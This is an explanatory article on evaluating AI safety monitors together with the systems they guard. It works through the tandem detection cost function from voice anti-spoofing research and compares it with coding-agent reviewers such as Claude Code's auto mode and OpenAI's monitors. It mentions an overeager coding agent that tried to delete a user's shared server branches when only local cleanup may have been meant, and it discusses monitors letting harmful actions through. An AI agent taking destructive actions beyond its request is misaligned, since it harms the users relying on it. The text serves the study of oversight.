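# Scoring AI safety monitors jointly with the systems they guard

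## Monitors, guarded systems and how detectors are scored

An AI safety monitor is a detector that watches another AI system and passes, blocks or flags what that system receives or does. The system it watches is called the guarded system, and may be a chatbot, a coding agent or a program that recognises voices. The two together form a cascade, or tandem system, whose outcome depends on the decisions of both. Developers usually test a monitor by itself on labelled examples and report how often it was right, but users experience the results of the whole cascade.

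Engineers built safety monitors long before language models. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the monitors that guard self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones. It describes a safety monitor as a component that checks for violations of a safety property and triggers a corrective action.

### A coding agent and its reviewer

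Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a language model that reads a user's files, runs commands and edits programs to carry out a request. In its original default mode, it asked the user to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and people who approve so many requests stop paying close attention to them. In auto mode, a second language model reviews actions before they run, in place of the user. The agent is the guarded system here and the reviewing model is the monitor.

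The harm at issue comes mostly from overeager agents. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. The reviewer checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, but not file reads or edits inside it. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

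This arrangement is now common, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test behind that decision. Researchers inserted one dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands.

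Monitors can run at several points. Claude Code has another on the input side, a probe that scans web pages, files and command output for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context and lets the material through. A chatbot's monitor may screen the finished answer before the user sees it. Ferreira and colleagues also describe monitors that read a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Other monitors check actions after they have happened. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran one over tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents in five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which staff reviewed. OpenAI's own deliberate tests set off many of them. Such a monitor cannot stop an action, but it can help people notice it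 sooner.

A block need not end the agent's task. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a separate reviewer agent examines any request to act outside the sandbox, a restricted workspace. According to OpenAI's documentation, after a refusal the main agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. Claude Code works similarly, and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic points out that a wrongly refused action therefore leads to a single retry, whereas a long task would be lost if every refusal ended the session. So how much damage a monitor's mistake does depends on how the guarded system responds, which a test of the monitor alone cannot measure.

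### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most detectors give each case a score that measures how suspicious it looks. The threshold is the score at which the monitor starts to block. A false block occurs when the monitor stops or flags something legitimate, and a false pass occurs when it lets something harmful through.

Suppose a tester runs a monitor on 1,000 legitimate actions and 100 harmful ones. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the monitor blocks every action that reaches the threshold. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

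| Threshold | Legitimate actions blocked (of 1,000) | Harmful actions passed (of 100) | False-block rate | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 2 | 30% | 2% |
| 40 | 120 | 5 | 12% | 5% |
| 50 | 80 | 8 | 8% | 8% |
| 70 | 20 | 15 | 2% | 15% |
| 90 | 4 | 45 | 0.4% | 45% |

The monitor and its scores are the same in every row. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 lets through 76 more legitimate actions, but also 37 more harmful ones. To lower both error rates at once, the developer needs a monitor whose scores better separate harmful actions from legitimate ones.

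Claude Code's reviewer makes a comparable trade by adding a second stage. A quick filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, gives a yes or no on each action. A slower stage then reasons about the actions the filter flagged. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of legitimate actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and let through 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions. With the second stage added, false blocks fell to 0.4% and false passes rose to 17%, a rough figure because it represents only about nine actions. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the same two-stage pipeline let through 5.7%. A monitor's error rate depends on the cases used to test it and is lower when those cases are easier.

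This trade-off appeared across most of the 22 language models tested in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The models judged 3,010 examples, half of them misbehaviour and half benign, and fewer false passes generally went with more false blocks.

The names of these errors are easy to misread because their meanings depend on which class a paper treats as positive, meaning the class the detector is meant to find. Papers on fake speech treat the legitimate user as the positive class. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), an overview of the fifth public challenge in detecting fake speech, therefore defines a "miss" as the rejection of genuine speech and a "false alarm" as the acceptance of fake speech. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) uses the same convention. Yang and colleagues treat misbehaviour as the positive class, so the two terms swap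 meanings.

| Event | Name used from here on | In anti-spoofing papers | Where misbehaviour is the positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor stops something legitimate | false block | miss | false alarm, false positive |
| The monitor lets something harmful through | false pass | false alarm | miss, false negative |

### One number for a whole curve

Researchers summarize a detector's results across thresholds to make detectors easier to compare. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful cases a detector catches against the share of legitimate cases it blocks, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

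Joining the points of the invented table with straight lines gives a high area, about 0.97. But nearly nine tenths of that area comes from false-block rates above 12%, where hardly anyone would run a coding agent. An improvement there raises the area as much as an equal improvement at a threshold somebody might use.

Speech researchers more often report the equal error rate (EER). As the threshold moves, one error rate rises while the other falls, and *QBFF* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic speech, defines the EER as their value when they are equal. In the table, the EER is 8%, at a threshold of 50. The EER is easy to compute and to compare across papers because it requires no assumption about how often attacks occur or how much harm they do. But it measures performance at a threshold that nobody may want to use. Anthropic added its second stage to reduce a false-block rate of about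 8%.

### Pricing the errors

The detection cost function (DCF) asks for those assumptions openly. It is the expected cost of a detector's errors per case:

DCF(t) = C_block × (1 − π) × P_block(t) + C_pass × π × P_pass(t)

Here t is the threshold, P_block and P_pass are the false-block and false-pass rates at that threshold, and C_block and C_pass are the costs of a single false block and a single false pass. The prior, π, is the assumed share of harmful cases in deployment, which may differ from their share in the test set.

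Wang and colleagues set the cost of a false block at 1, the cost of a false pass at 10 and the prior probability of an attack at 0.05, because attacks are uncommon but an undetected one does much more harm than a false block. With these values, the invented monitor's expected cost is 1 × 0.95 × 0.08 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.116 at the threshold where its error rates are equal. At a threshold of 70, it is 1 × 0.95 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.094. The higher threshold has the lower expected cost, although it lets through almost twice as many harmful actions.

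A raw cost of 0.094 is hard to interpret on its own, so evaluators divide it by the cost of the best policy that ignores the input. Here, passing everything would have a cost of 0.5 and blocking everything a cost of 0.95, so the normalised cost is 0.094 divided by 0.5, or about 0.19. A value above 1 would mean that the operator would do better without the monitor.

The weights reflect a judgment about the application and vary widely. NIST, the US standards institute, has run public tests of speaker recognition since 1996. Its 2024 plan (NIST, 2024) treats both errors as equally serious but assumes that the wanted speaker is present in only 1% or 0.5% of cases, so each percentage point of wrong acceptances counts 99 or 199 times as much as a point of wrong rejections. The weights are much closer in the speech-spoofing challenge, where a point of false blocks counts 1.9 times as much as a point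 of false passes.

With the challenge's weights, Claude Code's filter alone would have a weighted error of 0.114 and the two-stage pipeline 0.089. The filter alone becomes the better choice once a false pass is weighted more than about 15 times as heavily as a false block, so the error rates alone can't settle which configuration is better. The 5% prior is borrowed and probably much too high for ordinary coding sessions.

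The figure of 0.094 is the minimum cost among the five thresholds in the table, and the tester found it already knowing which actions were harmful. An operator has to fix the threshold beforehand, and choosing 50 would have given an actual cost of 0.116. Wang and colleagues rank detectors by minimum cost but also report the actual cost at a threshold calculated from the costs of errors and the prior. That threshold is suitable only if a detector's score can be read as a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much likelier the recording is if the speech is genuine than if it is fake. With the costs and prior they use, the detector should accept a recording unless it is more than 1.9 times as likely if the speech is fake as if it is genuine. *QBFF* uses the gap between actual and minimum cost to measure the loss from fixing the threshold in advance.

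EER and minimum cost can rank different detectors first. In a comparison of speech detectors in *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025), the detector with the lowest minimum cost, 0.117, had an EER of 5.44% and ranked outside the top ten on that measure. It probably did relatively well near the threshold that minimises cost and less well where the two error rates are equal. *Unmasking Deepfakes* suggests instead that the cost function favours models with better-calibrated scores. This is very unlikely to be the reason, because recalibrating scores without changing their order does not change the minimum cost, as Wang and colleagues note.

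### Two detectors in a row

All these measures, including the detection cost function, treat the monitor as if it worked alone. Voice authentication researchers encountered the limits of this approach early because the system being guarded is itself a detector with its own error rates. When someone phones a bank and claims to hold an account, a speaker verifier checks their identity by comparing their voice with a recording the account holder made at enrolment. A spoofing countermeasure checks whether the speech came from a live human or from a synthesiser, a voice converter or some other manipulation. The bank lets the caller in only if both accept. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) describes the countermeasure as a gate in front of the verifier, so the countermeasure is the monitor and the verifier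 is the guarded system.

Such a cascade meets three kinds of caller: the account holder, an ordinary impostor who imitates no one, and an attacker with fake speech. The verifier is poor at rejecting good fakes, and the countermeasure is poor at telling the account holder from an ordinary impostor, since both are real people speaking. Each system can make up for the other's errors. If the countermeasure mistakes an impostor's real voice for a fake, the mistake does no harm, because the bank should reject the impostor anyway. If a fake gets past the countermeasure, it does no harm as long as the verifier rejects it. A test of the countermeasure alone counts both events as errors. Kinnunen and colleagues question judging countermeasures by their EER when nobody uses them alone, and they propose a tandem detection cost function that weights the errors of the combined system.

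Two countermeasures placed in front of the same verifier might each face 100 fakes. The first passes five, all good enough to fool the verifier, so five attackers get in. The second passes ten, but the verifier rejects eight of them, so two get in. If their false-block rates are equal, any standalone measure at those thresholds scores the first one higher, even though it let in more attackers. A coding agent and its reviewer are also a cascade, though the agent is not a simple detector and can fail in many more ways. In such systems, too, the monitor with the better score might leave the worse system overall.

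## The tandem detection cost function, step by step

The tandem detection cost function, or t-DCF, is the average cost per call of the mistakes that a countermeasure and a speaker verifier make when they run together. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (*t-DCF*, 2018) derived it from the detection cost function that NIST uses for speaker recognition. The evaluator still weights each error rate by a prior and a cost, but must use separate tests of the two stages to work out how often the whole cascade errs. Kinnunen and colleagues simplified the function in 2020. Delgado, Evans and colleagues (*ASVspoof 2021*, 2021) made the simpler version the main metric for two of the three tasks in that year's speech-spoofing challenge.

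### How the cascade can err

In the speech literature, the bank's account holder is called a target, an ordinary impostor a nontarget, and an attacker with fake speech a spoof. The countermeasure either blocks a call, in which case the verifier never runs, or passes it to the verifier, which rejects the caller or lets them in. Three kinds of caller and three possible outcomes make nine combinations, of which four are errors.

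| Caller | Countermeasure blocks | Countermeasure passes, verifier rejects | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder (target) | error | error | correct |
| Impostor (nontarget) | correct | correct | error |
| Fake speech (spoof) | correct | correct | error |

Kinnunen and colleagues say the "wrong" detector has stopped the call when the countermeasure blocks an impostor or the verifier rejects a fake. They still assign these outcomes zero cost because the bank wanted the call stopped.

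The 2018 version of the function had four costs, one for each kind of error by each detector. An evaluator could therefore charge one price when the countermeasure turned an account holder away and another when the verifier did. The 2020 version has a single cost for both, because the customer suffers the same inconvenience either way. The three remaining costs attach to what finally happens to the caller:

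- C_reject is the cost of turning away an account holder.
- C_impostor is the cost of letting in an ordinary impostor.
- C_spoof is the cost of letting in an attacker with fake speech.

The order of the detectors does not affect these outcomes. In 2018 Kinnunen and colleagues also considered running the verifier before the countermeasure, and running the two side by side. In every arrangement, a caller gets in only if both detectors accept. When one detector runs first, the other has fewer calls to check.

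### Multiplying the error rates

The calculation needs five error rates. Two are for the countermeasure. P_block is the share of real speech it blocks, and P_pass is the share of fake speech it passes. The other three are for the verifier, one for each kind of caller the tester runs through it. V_reject is the share of account holders it rejects, V_impostor is the share of impostors it accepts, and V_spoof is the share of spoofs it accepts.

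The probability of each error then follows:

| Error | Probability, given that kind of caller |
|---|---|
| The countermeasure blocks an account holder | P_block |
| The countermeasure passes an account holder, but the verifier rejects them | (1 − P_block) × V_reject |
| Both accept an impostor | (1 − P_block) × V_impostor |
| Both accept a spoof | P_pass × V_spoof |

The first row omits the verifier's error rates because a blocked account holder's call fails whatever the verifier would have decided. P_block appears in the impostor's row because testers measure one false-block rate for all real speech, pooling account holders and impostors, since the countermeasure can hardly tell them apart.

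Multiplying the rates assumes conditional independence, meaning that within one kind of caller, an error by the countermeasure makes an error by the verifier neither more nor less likely. Kinnunen and colleagues make this assumption mainly because it allows different parties to measure the two detectors, even on different recordings.

Adding the priors and costs gives the full function:

t-DCF(s, t) = C_reject × π_holder × [P_block + (1 − P_block) × V_reject] + C_impostor × π_impostor × (1 − P_block) × V_impostor + C_spoof × π_spoof × P_pass × V_spoof

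Here s is the countermeasure's threshold, which determines P_block and P_pass, and t is the verifier's threshold, which determines the three V rates. The priors π_holder, π_impostor and π_spoof are the assumed shares of the three kinds of caller and add up to 1.

The speech papers illustrate the function with an imaginary bank. One call in twenty is a spoof, and 99% of the other callers are account holders, so the priors are 0.9405 for account holders, 0.0095 for impostors and 0.05 for spoofs. The costs are 1 for turning away an account holder and 10 for letting in an impostor or a spoof. Delgado and colleagues describe the values as arbitrary but meant to represent authentication.

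Suppose that this bank's verifier rejects 2% of account holders and accepts 2% of impostors and 60% of spoofs, while its countermeasure blocks 4% of real speech and passes 10% of spoofs. These error rates are invented. In 100,000 calls, the bank would expect the following:

| Error | Expected number | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The countermeasure blocks an account holder | 94,050 × 0.04 = 3,762 | 1 | 3,762 |
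| The countermeasure passes an account holder, but the verifier rejects them | 94,050 × 0.96 × 0.02 = 1,806 | 1 | 1,806 |
| Both accept an impostor | 950 × 0.96 × 0.02 = 18.2 | 10 | 182 |
| Both accept a spoof | 5,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| All errors | | | 8,750 |

The t-DCF is 8,750 divided by 100,000, or 0.0875 per call. Nearly two thirds of this comes from account holders who couldn't get in. Each of them costs only a tenth as much as an attacker, but there are far more of them. Ordinary impostors account for about 2%.

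### A countermeasure in front of a fixed verifier

Someone who builds a countermeasure often can't adjust the verifier behind it, which may belong to another company. In the speech challenges, too, the organisers run one common verifier, and the participants submit only their countermeasures' scores. The verifier's three error rates are then fixed numbers, which makes the function much simpler.

The share of account holders turned away, P_block + (1 − P_block) × V_reject, is the same as V_reject + P_block × (1 − V_reject). Expanding the impostor term in the same way and collecting everything that multiplies P_block or P_pass gives

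t-DCF(s) = C0 + C1 × P_block(s) + C2 × P_pass(s)

with the coefficients

C0 = C_reject × π_holder × V_reject + C_impostor × π_impostor × V_impostor

C1 = C_reject × π_holder × (1 − V_reject) − C_impostor × π_impostor × V_impostor

C2 = C_spoof × π_spoof × V_spoof

C0 is the cost that would remain if the countermeasure were perfect. It comes entirely from the verifier's mistakes with real people, so the countermeasure's developer cannot remove it. At the imaginary bank it is 0.9405 × 0.02 + 0.095 × 0.02 = 0.0207.

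C1 is the weight on false blocks. Its calculation starts with the prior for account holders times the cost of rejecting one, which is 0.9405. It then subtracts 2% of that, because the verifier would have turned away 2% of account holders anyway and blocking them does no additional harm. It subtracts a little more because the countermeasure, in blocking real voices, also happens to stop some impostors whom the verifier would have let in. The result is 0.9198.

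C2 is the weight on false passes, and it is proportional to the share of spoofs that the verifier accepts. Here that share is 0.60, so C2 is 10 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.3. If the verifier accepted every spoof, C2 would be 0.5.

The total is 0.0207 + 0.9198 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.10, which is again 0.0875. The developer needed only three numbers from the verifier's owner to calculate it, and did not have to run the verifier.

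Apart from the constant C0, this is an ordinary detection cost function, but the verifier has changed the weights. A percentage point of false blocks now counts about 3.1 times as much as a point of false passes. If the bank scored the countermeasure alone with the same priors and costs, the ratio would be 1.9, as in the 2024 speech-spoofing challenge of Wang and colleagues. Most of the difference arises because the verifier catches 40% of the spoofs by itself, so the countermeasure can be more lenient. If the scores are proper log-likelihood ratios, the countermeasure should block a recording only when its likelihood under fake speech is more than 3.1 times its likelihood under genuine speech. A bank whose verifier is just as good with real callers but accepts 95% of fakes should set the same countermeasure to block at a ratio of about 1.9. The best threshold for a countermeasure therefore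 depends on the verifier, even among banks that agree on every cost and prior.

This way of choosing a threshold is only as good as the estimate of V_spoof, a rate the tester measures on known attacks. Kinnunen and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how well a new attack will do against the verifier. They also had no formula for the best pair of thresholds when the bank can adjust both detectors, and left that problem open.

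The verifier's own threshold affects all three coefficients. C0 and C1 always add up to C_reject × π_holder, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. If the verifier rejects everyone, C0 rises to 0.9405 and C1 and C2 fall to zero, so no countermeasure can help or do damage. If the verifier accepts everyone, C2 reaches its maximum of 0.5 and the countermeasure is the bank's only protection against fakes.

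C1 can be negative. Suppose that 20% of callers were ordinary impostors, 75% were account holders, and the verifier accepted everyone. Then C1 would be 0.75 − 10 × 0.20 = −1.25. The bank would save money, on average, when the countermeasure mistook a real voice for a fake, because the average caller with a real voice would cost more to admit than to turn away. But the countermeasure would stop these impostors only by rejecting real voices at random. Stopping them is the verifier's job, so it would make more sense to raise the verifier's threshold.

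The challenge organisers set the verifier's threshold at its equal error rate, as in the example, where the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of account holders and wrongly accepts 2% of impostors. This threshold is poor for a bank with 99 account holders for every impostor, but Kinnunen and colleagues chose it to imitate a badly adjusted verifier.

### Why a missed spoof can cost nothing

A voice converter might produce natural-sounding speech that isn't much like the account holder's voice. The countermeasure will probably pass it because it sounds like a live human, but the verifier will probably reject it because it sounds like someone else. In 2018 Kinnunen and colleagues compared such a spoof to an ordinary impostor. If the spoof is a very good clone of the account holder's voice, the verifier will almost certainly accept it, so the system depends on the countermeasure to reject it.

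The function expresses this by multiplying P_pass by V_spoof. At the imaginary bank, the countermeasure passed 500 of the 5,000 spoofs, but the verifier stopped 200 of these, so the bank pays only for the other 300. A standalone test would count all 500 against the countermeasure. The countermeasure also gets no credit for blocking a spoof that the verifier would have rejected, because the bank is no better off. A developer who wants to lower the t-DCF should therefore work on the attacks that verifiers tend to accept. Kinnunen and colleagues calculated C2 separately for each kind of attack in the 2019 challenge data and found that it varied widely among the attacks that used speech synthesis and voice conversion.

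However, V_spoof is an average over all the spoofs in the test, so the t-DCF depends on how many spoofs the countermeasure missed but not on which ones. In the earlier example, two countermeasures each faced 100 fakes. The first passed five, all of which fooled the verifier, and the second passed ten, of which two did. Suppose the verifier by itself would accept 60 of the 100. The function would then estimate 5 × 0.6 = 3 successful attacks with the first countermeasure and 10 × 0.6 = 6 with the second. The true numbers are five and two, so the t-DCF gives the wrong countermeasure the better score, just as a standalone metric does. Because the errors of the two stages are not independent in this example, the evaluator would have to count the joint outcomes directly, or at least calculate the cost separately for each type of attack.

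### Four limiting cases

The function is easier to understand at its extremes, which Kinnunen and colleagues worked through in 2018.

| Case | Formula | Cost at the imaginary bank |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | C0 + C2 | 0.3207 |
| A countermeasure that blocks every call | C0 + C1 = C_reject × π_holder | 0.9405 |
| A perfect countermeasure | C0 | 0.0207 |
| A verifier that is perfect with real callers but accepts every spoof | C_reject × π_holder × P_block + C_spoof × π_spoof × P_pass | 0.0876 |

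Having no countermeasure is equivalent to having one that passes everything, so P_block is 0 and P_pass is 1. If there are no spoofs either, C2 disappears and what remains is exactly the cost function of NIST. For this reason Kinnunen and colleagues call the older function an optimistic t-DCF: it gives the right answer for a world in which nobody fakes a voice. (The 2018 paper prints the formula for this case with the verifier's rate of wrong acceptances in the first term, where the derivation requires its rate of wrong rejections.)

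If the countermeasure blocks every call, the bank loses all its customers, and the quality of the verifier doesn't matter because no calls reach it.

With a perfect countermeasure, the only remaining cost comes from the verifier's errors with real people. The difference between this cost and the cost without a countermeasure is the most that any countermeasure could reduce the cost. Kinnunen and colleagues calculated both costs on data from the 2015 speech-spoofing challenge. If 5% of calls were spoofs, the cost per call was 0.4061 without a countermeasure and 0.1601 with a perfect one, a difference of about 0.25. If only one call in a thousand was a spoof, the costs were 0.1709 and 0.1660, a difference of about 0.005, so even large differences between countermeasures could barely affect the cost.

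In the last case, the verifier is "perfect" only at its original task of telling the account holder from other real people. For these cases, Kinnunen and colleagues assumed the worst about the attacks, which is that the verifier gives fakes the same scores as the account holder. A verifier that never rejects an account holder will then accept every fake, so V_spoof is 1. At the imaginary bank, the new verifier would eliminate all mistakes with account holders and impostors except the countermeasure's own false blocks, which would lower the cost by about 0.02 per call. But it would also accept every fake that got past the countermeasure, whereas the old one stopped 40% of them, and this would add about 0.02 back. The total would go from 0.0875 to 0.0876. The bank would gain nothing from the upgrade, even though a standalone test would show the verifier's error rate falling from 2% to zero.

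### Comparing the cost with a fixed policy

Evaluators normalise the t-DCF as they do the ordinary cost function, dividing it by the cost of the best policy that ignores the input. Kinnunen and colleagues compare such policies to a lock that opens with any key, even a burglar's, and one that opens with no key, not even the owner's.

With a fixed verifier, only the countermeasure is under test. It could pass everything, at a cost of C0 + C2, or block everything, at a cost of C0 + C1. The cheaper of the two is the reference:

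normalised t-DCF(s) = [C0 + C1 × P_block(s) + C2 × P_pass(s)] / [C0 + min(C1, C2)]

At the imaginary bank, passing everything has the lower cost, 0.3207, so the normalised cost is 0.0875 divided by 0.3207, or 0.27. A perfect countermeasure would still score 0.065, because the verifier's errors remain. Speech researchers call this lower limit the ASV floor, after automatic speaker verification.

At a value of 1, the bank's cost is the same as if it passed every call straight to the verifier. Above 1, the countermeasure's false blocks cost more than the attacks it stops would have. This can easily happen with a decent countermeasure. Suppose the bank keeps the same countermeasure, threshold and verifier, but only one call in a thousand is a spoof. The countermeasure still blocks 4% of account holders, at a cost of about 0.039 per call, while the attacks it stops would have cost only about 0.005.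 The normalised cost is 2.2. With these error rates, the countermeasure is worth having only if more than about 0.7% of calls are spoofs.

The bank could respond by choosing a more lenient threshold. At the best possible threshold, the normalised cost never exceeds 1, because an extreme threshold turns the countermeasure into one of the two fixed policies. A value above 1 therefore always means the threshold was badly chosen. But a better threshold may not help much. Kinnunen and colleagues found that, with a spoof prior of 0.001, even the minimum cost for one of the leading countermeasures of 2019 was only slightly below 1.

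The reference changes if attacks are very common. Once more than about 14% of calls to the imaginary bank are spoofs, C2 exceeds C1, and the bank would lose less by blocking every call than by operating without a countermeasure. A score above 1 then means that the bank would lose less by blocking every call than by using the countermeasure, but the countermeasure might still be better than none.

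When the bank can adjust the verifier too, the score evaluates the whole cascade, and the reference is the cost of letting every caller in or of turning every caller away, whichever is lower. With the banking parameters, letting everyone in costs 10 × 0.0095 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.595, and turning everyone away costs 0.9405. The same cascade, with the same raw cost of 0.0875, now scores 0.15 instead of 0.27. Both scores are valid, but 0.15 measures the two detectors against letting every caller in, while 0.27 measures the countermeasure against the baseline of a bank that already has a verifier.

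Normalised costs can also mislead when compared across different attacks. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2019*, report that the best countermeasure for synthesised and converted speech in the 2019 challenge scored 0.0692 on all attacks together but 0.4418 on a single voice-conversion attack, A17, which they treat as the worst case. A perfect countermeasure would have scored 0.0627 and 0.4218. C0 depends only on real callers, so it is the same in both cases, and the perfect score can be so much higher for A17 only if C2 is much smaller. The published figures imply that A17 fooled the verifier about a tenth as often as the average attack. Undoing the normalisation shows that the best system's raw cost to the bank was about 5% lower against A17 alone than against all the attacks together. A17's normalised score is high because the verifier already stopped most of these fakes,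 which left little for a countermeasure to improve.

Published scores come in two versions. The 2019 challenge left out C0 and divided C1 × P_block + C2 × P_pass by the smaller of C1 and C2, so a perfect countermeasure scored 0. The imaginary bank's countermeasure would score 0.22 on that scale. Delgado and colleagues restored C0 for 2021. This change stretches and shifts the scale but can't alter the ranking of countermeasures tested with the same verifier, costs and priors. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, for example, still uses the older version so that readers can compare its results with those from 2019.

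Both versions require a cascade whose stages give separate scores. According to *a-DCF* (2024), an evaluator can't calculate the t-DCF for a single model that checks the speaker and the authenticity of the speech together. Partly for this reason, the t-DCF is no longer the main metric in the challenges. In 2024 Wang and colleagues ranked spoofing-resistant verifiers by a different cost function, which needs only one score per call, and reported the t-DCF as an additional result for entries with two identifiable stages. In *t-EER* (2023), Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues add that the evaluator must choose the costs and priors, which can be difficult or feel arbitrary.

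## What standalone error rates got wrong in the speech challenges

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which teams build countermeasures and the organisers test them on fresh recordings. The 2015 and 2017 challenges ranked countermeasures by their own EER, without pairing them with a verifier. This made it easy to take part and attracted researchers from outside speaker recognition. When the organisers proposed the t-DCF in 2018, they checked whether it would have ranked the ten best entries from each challenge differently.

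### Twenty entries scored again

Kinnunen and colleagues combined each entry's error rates with those of one verifier, whose threshold they kept fixed. They used the imaginary bank's costs and assumed in turn that 0.1%, 1% and 5% of calls were fake. The 2015 fakes came from speech synthesis and voice conversion, while the 2017 fakes were replayed recordings of real speech. The table gives some of the results, as minimum costs per call:

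| Challenge | Countermeasure | EER | Cost, 0.1% fakes | Cost, 1% fakes | Cost, 5% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | none | – | 0.1709 | 0.2146 | 0.4061 |
| 2015 | A | 1.57% | 0.1665 | 0.1696 | 0.1735 |
| 2015 | B | 2.55% | 0.1661 | 0.1670 | 0.1684 |
| 2015 | D | 3.65% | 0.1662 | 0.1677 | 0.1718 |
| 2015 | J | 7.83% | 0.1664 | 0.1702 | 0.1846 |
| 2015 | perfect | 0% | 0.1660 | 0.1653 | 0.1601 |
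| 2017 | none | – | 0.0307 | 0.1016 | 0.4169 |
| 2017 | S01 | 6.92% | 0.0277 | 0.0646 | 0.1126 |
| 2017 | S02 | 12.41% | 0.0305 | 0.0984 | 0.1847 |
| 2017 | S06 | 17.96% | 0.0291 | 0.0856 | 0.2429 |
| 2017 | perfect | 0% | 0.0228 | 0.0227 | 0.0217 |

In 2015, A had the lowest EER but ranked third on cost, behind B and D, when 5% of calls were fake. A cost only 0.0051 more per call than B. Over 100,000 calls, that difference would cost the bank as much as turning away 510 more account holders or letting in 51 more attackers. B achieved about 97% of the saving a perfect countermeasure would have brought, and A about 95%.

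Part of this reversal may come from how the 2015 organisers averaged error rates rather than from the verifier. They calculated an EER for each attack and averaged them, which in effect gives every attack its own threshold, while the t-DCF uses one threshold for all attacks. A countermeasure whose scores shift from one attack to the next will therefore look better on the averaged EER than on the t-DCF. The 2017 comparison avoids this problem because the organisers calculated a single EER over all attacks.

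The changes in rank were also larger in 2017. S02 had the second-lowest EER and S06 the sixth-lowest. With 5% fakes, S02 ranked second on cost and S06 ninth. With 1% fakes, S06 ranked second and S02 ninth, and S02 achieved only 4% of the possible saving, compared with 20% for S06. S01, which had the lowest EER, also had the lowest cost at all three priors.

When only one call in a thousand was fake, most entries nearly tied. All ten entries from 2015 had costs between 0.1661 and 0.1670, and J, which had the highest EER of the ten, narrowly beat A. Nine of the ten from 2017 had costs between 0.0291 and 0.0306, barely below the bank's cost of 0.0307 without any countermeasure.

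S02 and S06 changed places when the prior changed because the prior affects the relative weight of the two errors. The verifier can't explain the swap, since it was the same throughout, though Kinnunen and colleagues took the changes in ranking as a reason to assess countermeasures together with a verifier. The published costs imply that the verifier accepted about 79% of the 2017 fakes. At that rate, a percentage point of false blocks counts about 2.3 times as much as a point of false passes if 5% of calls are fake, and about 12 times as much if 1% are. The bank with fewer fakes therefore needs a more lenient threshold, and S06 does better there. Kinnunen and colleagues gave this explanation for the 2017 changes in 2020, writing that S02 performs well around the threshold where its two error rates are equal and worse elsewhere.

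At the bank where 1% of calls are fake, S02 set to its EER threshold would block 12.41% of real callers and let through 12.41% of fakes. The total cost would be about 0.15 per call, 50% more than with no countermeasure. Of the ten entries, only S01 would have been worth running at its EER threshold.

An ordinary cost function could have corrected most of this without a verifier. With the same priors and costs, it would weight false blocks 1.9 times as heavily as false passes when fakes make up 5% of the total, and 9.9 times as heavily when they make up 1%. Including the 2017 verifier raises both figures by about a fifth. The 2015 verifier made more difference, raising the weight from 1.9 to 3.2, because it accepted only about half of the fakes and made many mistakes with real callers.

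In the joint calculation, about 95% of B's cost in 2015, with 5% fakes, came from the verifier's errors with real people. Testing the countermeasure alone could not have revealed this. The bank would have gained far more from a better verifier than from a better countermeasure.

### Setting the threshold in advance

In their 2020 study, Kinnunen and colleagues set both thresholds in advance, using the 2019 challenge data. They chose the verifier's threshold to minimise the cost of its errors with real callers on the development data, the labelled recordings that teams use while building their systems. They then chose the countermeasure's threshold to minimise the t-DCF on the same data, and measured the actual cost on the evaluation data. For comparison, they calculated the cost with the countermeasure threshold that would have been best on the evaluation data.

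| Entry | Type of fake speech | Best threshold in hindsight | Threshold from development data |
|---|---|---|---|
| T05 | synthesis and voice conversion | 0.0367 | 0.3260 |
| T45 | synthesis and voice conversion | 0.0785 | 0.4989 |
| T28 | simulated replay | 0.0715 | 0.0718 |
| T45 | simulated replay | 0.0740 | 0.0769 |

These costs are normalised, so they aren't comparable with the raw costs from 2018. T05's cost was nine times as high with the threshold from development data as with its ideal threshold. A perfect countermeasure would have scored 0.0304, so the avoidable part of T05's cost rose from 0.0063 to 0.2956. T05 was the better of the two leading entries against synthetic and converted speech, but its cost with the development threshold was four times what T45's would have been with its ideal threshold. A bank choosing between them would have gained more from setting the threshold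 well than from picking the better entry.

The threshold for simulated replay carried over almost perfectly. Kinnunen and colleagues suggest that the variety of the attacks may explain the difference. Many researchers and teams had produced the synthetic and converted speech, whereas a single simulation with a few settings had generated all the replay attacks. This is plausible, but two datasets aren't enough to rule out other explanations. T05's cost in hindsight was a joint score with explicit priors and costs, but it didn't show how T05 would perform at a threshold fixed in advance.

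### Detectors and cascades in separate tracks

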